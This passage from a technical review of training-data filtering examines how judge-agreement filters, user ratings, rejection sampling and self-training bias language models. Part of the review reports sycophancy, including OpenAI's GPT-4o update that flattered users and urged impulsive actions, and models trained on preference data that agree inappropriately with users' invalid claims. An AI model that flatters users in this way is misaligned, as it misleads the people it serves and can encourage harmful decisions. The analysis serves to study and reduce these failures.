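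In the main experiments, the pool contained 36,864 examples and the target sample 1,024. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 8,192 selected examples in five setups, with ten runs of each. Models trained on the method's selections predicted new target text better than models trained on random selections. They also beat models trained on selections from LESS, an established gradient-based method, in four of the five setups. In some cases, good selection helped at least as much as doubling the amount of randomly chosen data. The gain was small when the pool and the target came from the same data set, as expected if the method works by finding examples similar to the target.

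In *DavIR*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues select examples by a related measure, the relative fall in an example's loss during fine-tuning. They report that training on the highest-scoring 6% of a standard instruction data set produced better models than training on all of it.

Jain and colleagues apply the same training to the model before measuring every example, and the text of each example is fixed in advance. A large change in their experiment shows that the example has something in common with the target, and another sample from the same target should give a similar result. A collapse of belief, by contrast, depends on which evidence happened to appear. If the developer restarted the conversation from the same point and drew new evidence, the belief would rise by 10 points six times in seven, and the average change over many restarts would be zero. Rereading the original conversation would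 not reveal this, because its evidence would stay the same.

Even so, the method could select examples that scored high by chance. Each score is an average over the tokens in an example, and averages over fewer tokens vary more. If tokens vary independently, the scores of 10-token examples vary five times as much as those of 250-token examples, so short examples are more likely to get the highest scores by chance. To counter this, the researchers divided the pool into ten groups by length and selected equally from each. In the main results, they also chose half of the final training set by score and the other half at random, partly to preserve diversity. Using only the highest-scoring examples worked better in two of the five setups and worse in the other three.

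The experiments measured how well the model predicted target text, not whether traits such as sycophancy changed. The symmetry applies to everything that affects the loss on the target sample, including tone and habits as well as content. If the target answers are accurate but flattering, the method will tend to select flattering examples too.

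## Audits of preference data filtered by judges and users

Large preference data sets contain many labels that a careful reader would reverse. Checking millions of pairs by hand is too expensive, so developers often use two judges, or a judge and a reward model, and keep only the pairs on which both agree. This works well if the two make different mistakes. If both favor a confident tone, they will agree on pairs where the preferred answer is confident but wrong, and the filter will keep those pairs.

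### Independent and shared errors

Suppose two judges label 100 preference pairs. On 80 of them, each judge is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. On the remaining 20, a shared bias makes them always agree, and they are wrong on 18. Each judge therefore makes 16 independent errors and 18 from the shared bias, an error rate of 34%.

If the developer keeps only the pairs on which the judges agree, all 20 biased pairs stay. Of the 80 ordinary pairs, an average of 51.2 stay because both judges are right and 3.2 because both are wrong. That leaves 74.4 pairs with 21.2 errors. The error rate falls to 28.5%, but the bias now accounts for 85% of the errors, up from 53%. This matters for training because Wilson and colleagues found that errors that follow a common rule add up, while random label errors largely cancel out.

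The table extends the example to other rules. Every added judge shares the bias except in the last row, where one of the two judges is right 80% of the time on all 100 pairs, independently of the other.

| Rule | Pairs kept | Errors | Error rate | Share of errors from the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge labels every pair | 100 | 34 | 34% | 53% |
| Two judges must agree | 74.4 | 21.2 | 28.5% | 85% |
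| Three judges must agree | 61.6 | 18.6 | 30.3% | 97% |
| Five judges must agree | 46.2 | 18.0 | 39.0% | over 99% |
| Majority of three judges labels every pair | 100 | 26.3 | 26.3% | 68% |
| Two judges must agree, and only one has the bias | 59.6 | 6.8 | 11.4% | 53% |

When a filter keeps only the pairs on which all judges agree, adding more judges with the same bias eventually makes the data worse than using one judge. The judges agree on fewer of the ordinary pairs, so fewer of those are kept, but the biased pairs always pass. Replacing one judge with an equally fallible one that lacks the bias helps far more than adding a third, fourth and fifth judge that share it.

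Real judges share some preferences. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two AI answers to a scientific question. Four language-model judges then compared the same answers. In a regression that held the other measured features constant, an answer whose citations were one standard deviation more varied than its rival's was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win among the researchers and 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to win among the judges. All four judges also favored answers with content missing from the other answer more strongly than the researchers did. An agreement filter built from any of these judges would leave both preferences in the data.

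Other preferences differed between judges. Gemma and Qwen strongly favored longer answers, while Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to compare responses, did not. Pairing Qwen with Skywork-Critic would therefore remove some of the length bias, but pairing it with Gemma would not. Telling the judges to disregard length changed at most 3% of their decisions.

A judge that differs from human preference is not always wrong. But these judges, unlike the researchers, could not open the cited sources, and this may be part of why they rewarded varied citations.

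### A filter anchored to human labels

The best results for an agreement filter come from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs to train reward models and curated them in two stages.

In the first stage, human annotators checked a small share of the pairs under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and to test code by running it. For other pairs, a group of language models voted on the label after seeing similar pairs that the annotators had already labeled. The researchers trained a reward model on the voted labels, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and looked for more pairs like them. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. They also trained a "gold" reward model on the human-checked labels alone.

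The second stage needed no further human work. In its stricter version, a pair kept its original label only if the gold model agreed with it, along with either the first reward model or the language-model judges. The researchers also tried flipping rejected pairs, reversing the label so that the losing response became the winner.

To test the filter, they asked people to judge random samples of kept and flipped pairs:

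| Reward model used as the filter | People agree with the kept label | People agree with the flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
| First-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| First-stage and gold models | 86% | 92% |

The dual filter scored 86% on kept pairs and 92% on flipped ones, compared with 69% and 57% for the smaller earlier model. Most of this gain came from the gold model's human labels rather than from agreement, since the gold model alone reached 84% and 88%. Combining the two earlier models gave no improvement over the better one, probably because they came from the same developer and shared many errors.

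The trained reward models show the same pattern. After eight rounds, a model trained on unfiltered pairs averaged 72.2 on a set of benchmarks. The average rose to 74.2 when a reward model and language-model judges filtered the pairs without human-labeled examples, and to 79.0 with human guidance. Adding flipped pairs raised the human-guided score to 83.0 but barely changed the score without human guidance.

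Human labels did not always help much either. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while those with the full protocol, including the search engine and other tools, improved it by 3.2. A second opinion seems to help most when it draws on information the first one lacked.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their filter reduces systematic errors instead of amplifying them. The human check measures only how many errors remain, so it does not show whether the filter reduced the systematic ones. In the example above, the error rate falls while the share of errors from the shared bias rises to 85%. The 14% of kept labels that people rejected could be random or could mostly favor one style.

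The check could also miss a bias that people and models share. If both prefer confident answers, a confident wrong answer passes both the filter and the human check. The annotators were allowed to consult language models, which makes a shared bias more likely. Each filter kept different pairs, so part of the gap between 86% and 69% may reflect easier pairs. The paper gives no sample size for the check, so the small difference between the gold model and the dual filter could be due to chance.

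A benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers provides better evidence on bias. In its hardest condition, the new 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the right answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor of the same size. This suggests that the new data reduced at least some style biases, though the comparison covers the whole curation process, not just the agreement filter.

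### Whether agreement selects easy pairs

Judges should agree more often when one response is clearly better, so an agreement filter might keep only pairs that people find easy. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) tested this on data meant for evaluating judges rather than for training.

Customer-service agents attempted the same task twice, under instructions to do well, acceptably or badly on a criterion such as friendliness. The attempt instructed to do better counted as the winner. Two language-model judges, one after the other, then compared the attempts, and either could veto a pair by preferring the intended loser. Six people judged 150 of the unfiltered pairs, with three people judging each pair, and rated their confidence as 0 for a guess, 1 for leaning or 2 for certain.

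Filtering raised the share of labels that the human majority agreed with from 73.3% to 84.6%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first judge, which removed 36 pairs, including 22 whose labels the human majority rejected. The second judge removed ten more pairs, but the human majority agreed with the labels on eight of them.

Mean confidence rose only from 1.49 to 1.51 after filtering. Chang and colleagues take this small change as a sign that filtering did not make the data trivially easy. However, the first mean includes the kept pairs, which shrinks any difference. The 46 removed pairs averaged about 1.45, or 0.06 below the kept ones. With so few removed pairs, the study could detect only differences of about 0.20 or more, so it rules out a large shift toward easy pairs but not a moderate one.

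Other results from the same project show that the filter did favor clear contrasts. When one attempt aimed to be good and the other bad, 72% of the generated pairs passed, compared with 53% to 57% for smaller contrasts. The pass rate was 70% for friendliness pairs and 52% for pairs on clarity of communication. Before any filtering, people had also found the friendliness labels more accurate than the clarity labels (90% against 62%). The researchers retried each rejected task up to twice, so the final data were still fairly balanced, with 355 friendliness pairs and 316 clarity pairs.

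### What disagreement contains

People often disagree about which response is better because they want different things, so a filter that discards disagreement removes more than noise. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues traced disagreements in human-labeled preference data to underspecified requests, differing tastes in style, differing views on when a model should refuse, and annotation errors. Only the annotation errors are noise in the usual sense. They also found that standard reward models and language-model judges tend to pick a clear winner even when people are divided.

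The *PADMÉ* panels also disagreed often, splitting two to one on 73 of the 150 pairs. Guessing does not explain all of this disagreement, because even on the 41 pairs where all three people were certain, agreement was only 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across all pairs, human agreement was 0.35 before filtering and 0.38 afterward, so agreement between two models on a pair did little to predict whether people would agree.

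Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agree can make a moderate preference look like near consensus. Suppose 70% of people prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer brief ones. Three randomly chosen annotators will all prefer the detailed answer 34.3% of the time and all prefer the brief one 2.7% of the time, so 93% of the remaining pairs favor the detailed answer. In the standard reward model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that one is preferred to the other. The original split implies a difference of 0.85, and the filtered data imply a difference of 2.54, exactly three times as large. A model trained on that reward would be optimized as if only 7% of people preferred brief answers.

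The effect is stronger when a single judge checks human votes. If the judge always prefers the detailed answer, keeping only the votes it agrees with removes the votes of everyone who preferred the brief one. In the citation study, the researchers had no significant preference for length, while Gemma and Qwen strongly favored longer answers. Using either model to check the researchers' votes would tend to discard votes for shorter answers, even when the researchers had judged carefully.

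Developers can avoid this by storing the vote counts instead of dropping divided pairs. A reward model can then learn that a 70–30 split is a mild preference. But vote counts do not distinguish differing tastes from mistakes, so developers would still need to examine some divided pairs.

### Reward-based filtering of open data

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five open preference data sets with a reward model that had not been used to choose the preferred responses. In four of the five, the reward model scored the preferred response above the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The exception contained only programming problems, where errors are easier to recognize.

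A mismatch can mean that the label is wrong, the reward model is wrong, or the two responses are almost equally good. In the human check in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people agreed with the earlier reward models in only 57% to 61% of the cases where those models disagreed with a label, which gives a rough estimate of how often the label is wrong. If the audit's reward model was similarly reliable, about 40% of the pairs discarded by dropping every mismatch would have correct labels.

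Djuhera and colleagues recommend filtering by reward only in combination with other signals. Their first mixture kept pairs with well-written prompts in which the reward model agreed with the label. It also required the preferred response to score above a cutoff, which differs from requiring a wide gap between the two responses' scores. The mixture was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five original sets. Training on it slightly raised two models' average scores across 14 benchmarks, but both models got worse at programming and at following precise instructions.

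Requests for information made up 28.5% of the new mixture, down from either 38% or 48.6% of TuluDPO (the paper gives both figures). The share of reasoning tasks fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. Some of this shift in tasks came from combining five data sets with different contents rather than from the filter.

To repair the mixture, the researchers added 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs, then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with high rewards but only average prompts. The final version outperformed TuluDPO on average in all eight models they tested, with 30% fewer pairs. The audit had labeled every pair by task, so they could see which tasks the filter had reduced. They did not track traits such as flattery or overconfidence, and the benchmarks mostly measured knowledge and skill, so they could have missed a change in those traits.

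### Agreeable answers in human preference data

Researchers have long suspected that preference data make models sycophantic because people reward answers that agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested this at Meta on 63,710 comparisons from three data sets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to an open website voted between responses. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four responses, and the researchers converted these choices into pairs.

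A language-model grader rated each response from 0 (strongly challenges the user's claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). It also flagged inappropriate agreement, meaning that the response failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. On 299 test examples, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

| Data set | Comparisons | Preferred response more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
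|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two responses were equally agreeable. People preferred agreeable answers, but often when agreement was right. For accurate factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

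One exception is Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23.4 points when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Rewarding appropriate agreement may also teach a model to agree in general, but the researchers did not train any models on these labels to test this. Small gaps can still matter if a developer selects repeatedly, and in Africa and Mani's experiments sycophancy usually persisted when a reward model chose the responses.

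The results also varied with the annotators. On contested factual claims, the gap in Community Alignment was +1.1 points overall but −4.4 among annotators in the United States, who more often chose the less agreeable answer. The U.S. figure comes from only 684 comparisons, and the data sets also differ in their instructions and topics, so the audit cannot show how much of any difference is due to the annotators.

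The measured amount of sycophancy depended heavily on the judge. Three language models graded the same 28,402 responses and flagged inappropriate agreement in 42.1%, 32.2% and 30.6% of them. The gap was positive in every data set with all three judges, so its direction is fairly secure, but its size is less certain. For HH-RLHF, it ranged from 7.1 to 10.6 points.

In those figures, the strictest and most lenient judges of sycophancy gave the same verdict on 78% of responses. A filter that required them to agree would drop the other 22%, about three quarters of which only the stricter judge had flagged. This would remove many borderline cases, which a model may need to learn where support becomes flattery. These two judges both belong to Google's Gemini family, and they agreed with each other more than either did with the third judge, Anthropic's Claude. With only three judges, this is weak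 evidence that related models share errors.

Judges can also share a bias because they follow the same instructions. In another experiment, the researchers chose 20 appealing values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write a grading guide for each. The guide for supportiveness included an instruction to reward responses that validate the user's views, although the researchers had not mentioned agreement when requesting it. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model on each guide and, separately, on a guide favoring the opposite value.

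After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the original guides agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite guides and 37.9% for a neutral guide. The original guide produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite for all 20 values, but with 20 randomly chosen values the differences went in both directions. Two unrelated models that follow the same guide could therefore agree on a flattering answer even if neither would otherwise favor it.

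### User ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

Ratings from users have their own problems, even though they seem to avoid those of AI judges. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

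OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT‑4o's training. It used the ratings as a reward rather than a filter, but the two have similar effects. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

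The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that evaluations and small user trials did not catch the model's excessive friendliness, although some experts had concerns about the model's style. None of the tests looked specifically for excessive friendliness, and OpenAI released the update because the results were positive. According to the report, several training changes combined to cause the problem, and ChatGPT's new memory feature made it worse.

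OpenAI added user ratings to training, and it attributes the flattery partly to the resulting balance of rewards. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

A further claim is that the people who choose to rate are unrepresentative. This is an inference, though a plausible one, because a person's reaction to an answer can affect whether they rate it. Suppose 1,000 users see a flattering answer and 1,000 see a candid one, and 60% of each group like what they see. Users who enjoy flattery and users annoyed by candor are the most likely to respond:

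| | Flattering answer | Candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like it | 600 | 600 |
| Thumbs-up ratings | 30 (5% of them) | 12 (2% of them) |
| Users who dislike it | 400 | 400 |
| Thumbs-down ratings | 8 (2% of them) | 20 (5% of them) |
| Positive share of ratings | 79% | 38% |

The ratings show a strong preference for flattery that users as a whole do not have. Collecting more ratings of this kind would not correct the bias.

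But ratings could produce sycophancy even if every user gave them. If 70% of all users like the flattering answer when they read it and 60% like the candid one, the ratings represent users accurately and still reward flattery. The harm, such as a bad decision that the answer encouraged, appears only later. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback and its plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction both fit this explanation better.

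The Meta audit gives mixed evidence on self-selection. Chatbot Arena's voters are volunteers, and their preference for agreeable answers was slightly weaker overall than that of the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, but much stronger on invalid moral claims. A more direct test would be to ask a random sample of users to rate the last answer they received and compare those ratings with volunteered ones. If the random sample favored flattery just as much, reweighting the raters would not solve the problem, and the developer would need to measure what happened to users afterward.

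## Records of repeated rejection sampling

The GPT-4o episode involved a single update, but developers who train a model on its own accepted outputs usually run several rounds. Each round builds on the outputs that the previous filter kept. Most public records of such training come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

### Rhyming in Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), on Meta's family of open chat models, gives an early report of a side effect. In each round, the developers sampled k answers to each prompt from their latest 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned on the one a reward model scored highest. Up to the third version, they used only answers from the previous round. The model improved overall, but the third version was worse than earlier versions at composing rhyming lines. In later rounds the developers added the best answers from all earlier rounds,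 and they say this fixed the problem.

The developers noticed the loss by reading outputs and published no figures for the loss or the recovery. A reward model that put little weight on rhyme would explain the loss, because nothing in the selection would then protect the skill. Ordinary forgetting, which the developers mention and which can happen in any fine-tuning, would also explain it. Adding older answers fixed the problem, but that doesn't show which explanation is right. Older answers come from models closer to the starting point, which should limit drift, but adding them also gives the developers more candidates to choose from.

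The developers also had to keep adjusting the sampling temperature. When a model that had gone through this training produced 10 to 100 samples per prompt, its best sample scored highest at a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3. Higher temperatures add variety, so the need for them suggests that the model's answers had become more alike.

### Hard problems that drop out

A filter for correct answers favors easy prompts, as the formula for the kept data implies. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in a widely used data set. The data set's developers had sampled answers to the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems graded by people from level 1 to level 5, and kept the correct ones. Level 5 is the largest group in the original collection, but answers to level 5 problems made up only 10.5% of the data set. For 51.1% of the level 5 problems, it contained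 no new correct answer.

A model could have solved most of these problems with more attempts. When Tong and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model 100 attempts at each of 500 MATH test problems, it solved about 90% of them at least once, and with enough attempts it solved more than 99%. The usual practice of giving every problem the same number of attempts therefore discards many problems that the model could solve.

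The researchers tried two remedies, both with a limit on attempts. In the "uniform" version, the model kept answering each problem until it had 40 correct answers. In the "difficulty" version, the target rose in proportion to the model's failure rate, up to 192 correct answers for the hardest problems, with at least one for every problem. For comparison, the researchers used the same model and ordinary rejection sampling to build a data set of the same size, about 590,000 examples. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on each data set.

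| Model trained | Ordinary rejection sampling | Uniform | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The data sets contain the same number of examples from the same generator, so the differences come mainly from how many answers each problem contributed. The study is therefore one of the better tests of the bias toward easy prompts. The bias lowered the scores of the two weaker models by 3 to 5 points and those of the two stronger ones by about 1. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, so new problems would help them more than new answers.

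Favoring hard problems lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems, where the difficulty version scored 0.6 to 1.4 points below ordinary rejection sampling in all four models. Without the guarantee of one answer per problem, easy problems disappeared from the smaller data sets and GSM8K accuracy fell by about 8 points. Adding a single correct answer to the ordinary data for each missing hard problem barely improved accuracy on MATH, so hard problems seem to need many examples each.

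The remedy also takes a lot of computing. The researchers generated about 150 million answers, which took roughly 160 days on one high-end processor, and kept fewer than one in 200. They estimate that 5 million answers would have been enough for 90% of problems to reach the uniform target, and a little over 15 million for the difficulty target. Extra attempts also make a lucky correct answer more likely, so a solution found once in 2,000 attempts may rest on faulty reasoning.

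Later researchers adopted the diagnosis and looked for versions that needed less computation. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a model's own outputs. The model gets 2 attempts at every problem, then 10 more at those it has not solved, then 100 more at those that remain. If its chance of success on each attempt at a problem is 5%, the probability that it has solved the problem is 10% after the first stage, 46% after the second and 99.7% after the third. Such a problem would yield about five correct answers on average if it reached the last stage, while a problem solved in the first stage yields at most two, so the schedule can overcorrect. The researchers then select answers of medium length, which adds a filter on a trait unrelated to difficulty.

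### Putting failed attempts to use

Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, examined what the filter discards. They had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model attempt problems from a large collection 16 times each. For about 40% of the problems, almost all of its attempts succeeded, and for about 18%, almost all failed. Its results were mixed on the rest.

The model tended to give a wider variety of wrong answers on harder problems, but on some problems it failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. Deng and colleagues interpret this second pattern as a fixed misunderstanding. On such problems, a majority vote would choose the wrong label by a wide margin.

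Their method, trajectory fusion, joins failed attempts and a correct one into a single training example. A short phrase after each failure marks it as a mistake, and the correct solution comes last. The number of failures to include is

k = min(k_max, α × r × u)

where r is the share of attempts that failed, u is the number of different wrong answers, α is a constant and k_max is an upper limit. Suppose α is 1 and half of the 16 attempts fail. If they give four different wrong answers, the example includes two failures, and if they give two, it includes one. The method takes the most common wrong answers first and uses the shortest attempt that led to each. With no failures, the example is the same as in ordinary rejection sampling.

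The comparison runs used the same problems and correct solutions, without the failures. With 15,000 training examples, fusion raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six benchmarks from 27.9 to 34.0. With 100,000 examples, the gain was about 2.5 points. For DeepSeekMath, the corresponding gains were about 3 and 2 points.

Some of this could come from length, since a fused example contains more text and the trained model may make several attempts before it settles on an answer. A further test partly addresses this by holding the average number of failures per example constant and changing only which failures were used. Training on failures with different wrong answers gave 43.2% on MATH, compared with 40.7% for repeated instances of the same wrong answer, and the model trained on them wrote answers about a third shorter. The content of the failures therefore matters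 as well as their number.

Every failure in the fused data is followed by a correction, much as in the filtered self-correction data that Kumar and colleagues tested. But the fused data also include solutions that were correct on the first attempt.

Trajectory fusion does not restore problems with no correct sampled solution, because each example needs at least one. The solutions come from a separate teacher model, so the study is more about rejection sampling in general than about training a model on its own outputs.

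With DeepSeekMath as the starting model, ordinary rejection sampling on Deng and colleagues' 100,000 examples averaged 50.2. The earlier remedy, the difficulty version of *DART-Math*, averaged 49.4 with 590,000 examples. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different teachers, but the newer data also covered many more problems. That fits Tong and colleagues' suggestion that strong models benefit more from new problems.

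### Gains in a model that never trained

All of these studies compare average scores, which don't show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or only solves familiar ones more reliably. Some researchers now track individual problems instead, but Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Gains* that the usual way of tracking them shows progress where there is none.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for three rounds of 256 problems each, using LoRA and at most one example per problem. One version trained on answers that matched the known correct answer, another on answers that agreed with the majority of eight attempts, and a third on correct answers from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model. The third version served as a positive control, meaning it should produce a visible effect if the test can detect one. The researchers also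 ran the same evaluation on a copy of Qwen3-8B that received none of this training.

The test for new abilities used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with 128 attempts per problem. A common method is to list the problems a model never solved before training and count how many it solves at least once afterward. The frozen model failed all 128 attempts on 25 problems in its first evaluation, then solved seven of them in its second, an apparent gain of 28% without any training.

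Suppose a model's true chance of solving a problem is 1 in 200. It fails 128 times in a row with probability 0.995¹²⁸, or 53%, so the problem often counts as unsolved after the first evaluation. The model has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in another 128 attempts, and solving the problem then counts as a new ability. For each of the frozen model's seven gains, exactly one of the 128 attempts was correct.

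An evaluation can repeat a filter's error through regression to the mean. The evaluator picks problems because of an extreme score, here zero, and then treats that score as the true starting point. After training on correct answers, the model solved 32% of these previously unsolved problems, and after training on majority votes, it solved between 17% and 36% in three runs. But the frozen, untrained model solved anywhere from 0% to 36% when it was evaluated repeatedly. Without that comparison, the gains would look like strong evidence that self-training creates new abilities.

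Requiring two correct answers instead of one removes all seven false gains, but Xu and colleagues found that the rule did not eliminate false gains in a larger set of data. Every training run had begun with an evaluation of the same untrained model, which gave them 11 evaluations to compare in 110 ordered pairs. Under the two-answer rule, the untrained model still appeared to gain an average of 5.8% of the problems it had not solved. A developer who measured the untrained model only once would have put that figure at zero.

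To address this, they combined the 11 evaluations of the untrained model into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and tested whether each problem's success rate was significantly higher after training, correcting for testing 60 problems at once. They also held out each of the 11 evaluations in turn and treated it as the result of training, and the test found no gains in any of them.

Fresh measurements also fix the problem when researchers select test items by difficulty. In another part of the study, Xu and colleagues wanted problems that the model solved about half the time. They chose 1,163 based on eight attempts at each, then measured all of them again with 128 new attempts and used only the new results as the baseline. Chance errors in the first measurement therefore affected which problems were chosen but not the changes the researchers later recorded.

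Testing each problem only once is much less reliable. On 200 problems from MATH, the untrained model appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six others between two evaluations, even though the researchers always took the most probable next token. Part of the reason is that servers process requests in batches, which slightly changes the arithmetic. In a separate check, sending requests one at a time reduced changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

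### What self-training added

The teacher's outputs and the model's own outputs gave very different results on the corrected test. The last column counts improvements among the 22 AIME problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

| Source of training signal | Change in AIME accuracy, in points | Rarely solved problems improved |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, filtered by correct answer | +1.8 | 2 |
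| Own answers, filtered by majority vote (three runs) | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own answers, majority vote as a reinforcement learning reward | +1.6 | 1 |
| Teacher's answers, filtered by correct answer (three runs) | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
| No training | none | 0 |

Training on the teacher's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems, while the three forms of self-training improved results on 0 to 2. In a regression, the teacher's larger overall gain did not explain this difference. The first and fourth rows use the same filter, so the difference between them comes from who wrote the answers. The theory predicts this result if a filter can only change how often a model gives answers it already produces.

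The evidence is weaker for problems the model could not solve at all. The model never solved 10 of the 22 problems in 1,408 attempts. Across all runs, the teacher improved results on five of these and self-training on two, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-training also had little opportunity to reach such problems, because the model could already solve at least 80% of its training problems within four attempts. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to short training of this kind.

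The first two rows are close to a direct comparison of filters because they used the same model, problems and training method. However, majority voting kept 246 to 254 examples per round, while the check for correct answers kept 205 to 220. Although 19% to 30% of the majority answers were wrong, the two filters gave similar results on AIME. The difference between them was smaller than the variation among the three majority-vote runs.

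### Losses behind a rising average

The 1,163 problems of middling difficulty showed what training took away. Xu and colleagues counted a problem as solved at the start if the model got it right in at least half of its 128 attempts. To count as lost, it then had to fall below 41%, which is two standard errors under one half:

½ − 2 × √(1 / (4 × 128)) ≈ 0.41

By this measure, training on correct answers damaged 106 problems and training on majority votes damaged 88. The untrained model appeared to lose about 8 over the same number of evaluations. Its success rate on a problem never changed by more than 23.4 percentage points, and more than half of the losses in each trained model were larger than that.

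Average accuracy rose at the same time, from 55.0% to 60.6% with correct answers and to 59.0% with majority votes, because the models gained 149 and 145 problems, respectively. A developer who looked only at the average would see steady improvement. On a subset of 175 problems, training on majority votes produced a net gain in one run and a net loss in the other two, while training on correct answers produced a net gain in all three.

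Wrong labels cannot explain the damage from the first filter, since every final answer it kept was correct. The losses could reflect the crowding out of rare methods that Bu and colleagues describe, or they could come from fine-tuning itself, since training on almost anything can disturb a model. The frozen copy shows how much change comes from measurement error, but the study had no run on randomly chosen answers to isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

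The damage rate would probably be lower on ordinary problems. The researchers chose problems near the 50% line, where a moderate change is enough to count as a loss. The model had also probably seen many of these problems in its early training, so in some of the losses it may have forgotten a memorized answer.

The model trained on the teacher's answers seemed to lose 177 problems, more than either form of self-training. But it had picked up the teacher's long-winded style, and after one round the length limit cut off 65% of its answers before they reached a conclusion. Xu and colleagues therefore excluded these losses from their analysis. They report that accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5% among answers that finished. That comparison also selects on an outcome, namely whether an answer finished. Answers to easy problems are shorter and more likely to finish, so the rise may overstate the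 improvement.

### Scores that rise and then collapse

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it learned to solve programming problems, with a reward for code that passed its tests. In one 200-step run, its success rate rose from 25% to 81% within the first 50 steps and then fell almost to zero. The type of problem and the reward stayed the same, so the model was not forgetting one task while learning another. Lin believes continued training narrowed the model's code to a few brittle patterns.

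The training method was REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning closely related to rejection sampling. Lin's version did not subtract the group's average reward, so if failed code earned 0, only passing responses directly influenced the update. The main difference from rejection sampling is that REINFORCE draws new samples from the current model at every step.

Lin tested remedies by training models in chains of ten 20-step runs, each continuing from the one before. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average success rate at the end of the chain.

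| Method | Success rate at the end | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE, with rules for restarting or shortening the next run | 13.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE, with early stopping | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO, with early stopping | 17.0% | 3 |

Early stopping based the length of each run on the step at which the previous run peaked, and carried the best version of the model forward. Early stopping and GRPO each had a higher average score than plain REINFORCE, but the combination had a lower average than either because one of its three chains fell to zero in the last run. All of these averages were below the 25% the model scored before training.

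In a smaller test, a penalty for moving away from a reference model didn't help, although it limits drift in theory. Over three runs of 50 steps, the model with a fixed penalty ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, and the one without a penalty ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. Lin attributes this to the penalty tying the model to the damaged version left by the previous run.

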